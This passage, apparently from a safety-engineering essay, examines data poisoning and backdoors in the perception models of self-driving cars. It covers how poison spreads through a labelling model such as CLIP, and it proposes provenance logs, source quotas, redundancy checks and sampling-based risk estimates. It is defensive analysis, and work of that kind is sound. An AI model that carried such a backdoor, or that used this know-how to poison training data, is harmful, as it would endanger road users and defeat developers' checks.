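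*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, addresses the problem more directly. It lists poisoning, bias and omission as possible flaws even in carefully curated training data. Its definition of integrity requires data to be correct, true and unaltered, and its definition of traceability requires a link back to the source. An altered copy of KITTI would fail this definition of integrity if the developer had a trusted original to compare it with.

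### The case that the risk is small

A company could reasonably reply that its data are hard for outsiders to reach. It records with its own cars, stores the files on its own servers, limits who can change them and logs every change. An outsider can't add data to this collection by buying an expired domain or uploading a picture. The only remaining route is to put an object beside the road, which requires a lot of luck. Researchers have not demonstrated such an attack from start to finish, and a 2024 review found no known poisoning attacks on autonomous vehicles.

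An attacker who wants to cause a crash also has easier options, such as covering a stop sign or dropping something on the road, that don't involve waiting months for a company to retrain its model. The perception model is also only one part of a car that may have maps, simpler obstacle checks and an emergency braking system.

This is a strong argument for a company that does everything itself. Hawkins's traffic-sign project, with trained staff labelling 52,000 images, would be a difficult target if access to the files were well controlled. The argument gets weaker as the pipeline opens up:

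- Customers' cars and outside suppliers provide recordings that the company didn't make.
- Employees and contractors with legitimate access can get past controls designed for outsiders.
- Public models such as CLIP, used in some labelling pipelines, learned from huge web collections. In-house recording doesn't protect a company from poison in the data that trained its labelling model.

The absence of known incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor causes no incidents until someone triggers it. The risk for a closed pipeline is still probably low. A safety case should state that claim openly and support it with access logs, supplier audits and a list of every outside model, so that an assessor can challenge it.

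### What a sounder argument would need

The first requirement is provenance, a record of where each sample came from and what has happened to it since. For a driving frame, the record could include the car, the time and place, a cryptographic hash of the original file, each later change, and the version of the model that labelled it. The data generation log in AMLAS is a natural place to keep this record, although Hawkins and colleagues designed the log to explain the developers' decisions.

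The labelling model's version matters because poison can spread beyond the files an attacker touched. Suppose a company learns in June that a supplier's recordings from March were poisoned. It deletes them, but a labelling model trained on them in April has since labelled 2 million frames from the company's own cars. Some of those labels may be corrupted even though the frames are clean. To undo the damage, the company has to find every label the April model produced, relabel those frames with an earlier version, and retrain every model that learned from the old labels. It can do this only if it kept the earlier versions and the records linking each version to the data.

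Quarantine makes a rollback less likely to be needed. The company holds back data from a new source until it has run its checks, and limits how much any one source can contribute. If no car can supply more than 20 training frames of a given class, an attacker who needs 100 has to control or deceive at least five cars. The limit can also exclude valuable recordings from cars that often encounter rare objects. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to service, which would be a sensible time to check which new sources have entered the training data.

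If a safety case relies on two sensors for redundancy, their training labels should come from sources that don't share a model or a dataset. Full separation is expensive, since auto-labelling is cheap partly because one large model can label the data for both sensors. A company could instead have people label a few thousand LiDAR scenes without seeing the camera model's output, then use those labels to count how often the camera and LiDAR models miss the same object. If joint failures are far more common than they would be if the models failed independently, the redundancy claim is wrong. Even if they aren't, a backdoor could still make both models fail together, so the company would also have to explain why a single labelling model could not have introduced the same trigger into both.

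The safety case should state the remaining risk in numbers, not just that reviewers checked a random sample. For example, if reviewers examined 3,000 random frames and found no poison, the company could report 95% confidence that the poisoning rate is below 0.1%, provided the reviewers would have recognised every poisoned frame. In a dataset of 10 million frames, a rate just under 0.1% means almost 10,000 poisoned frames, so the review alone can't rule out an attack that needs only 100. The company would have to rely on access controls or other defences for the remaining risk, and the safety case should state this.

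Safety engineers often express acceptable risk as a rate, and Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. A rate suits poisoning poorly because an attacker decides when the trigger appears. The method in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, is more suitable. Security engineers identify what an attacker might want to alter and how they could reach it, rate the feasibility and potential harm of each route, and decide how to respond. For training data, the analysis would cover the recording cars, the selection software, the labelling model and any weights from outside. If the safety case assumes that no outsider can insert more than 20 frames of one class, the evidence has to come from the security analysis. The safety team then has to reopen its argument whenever a new supplier or labelling model casts doubt on that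 number.
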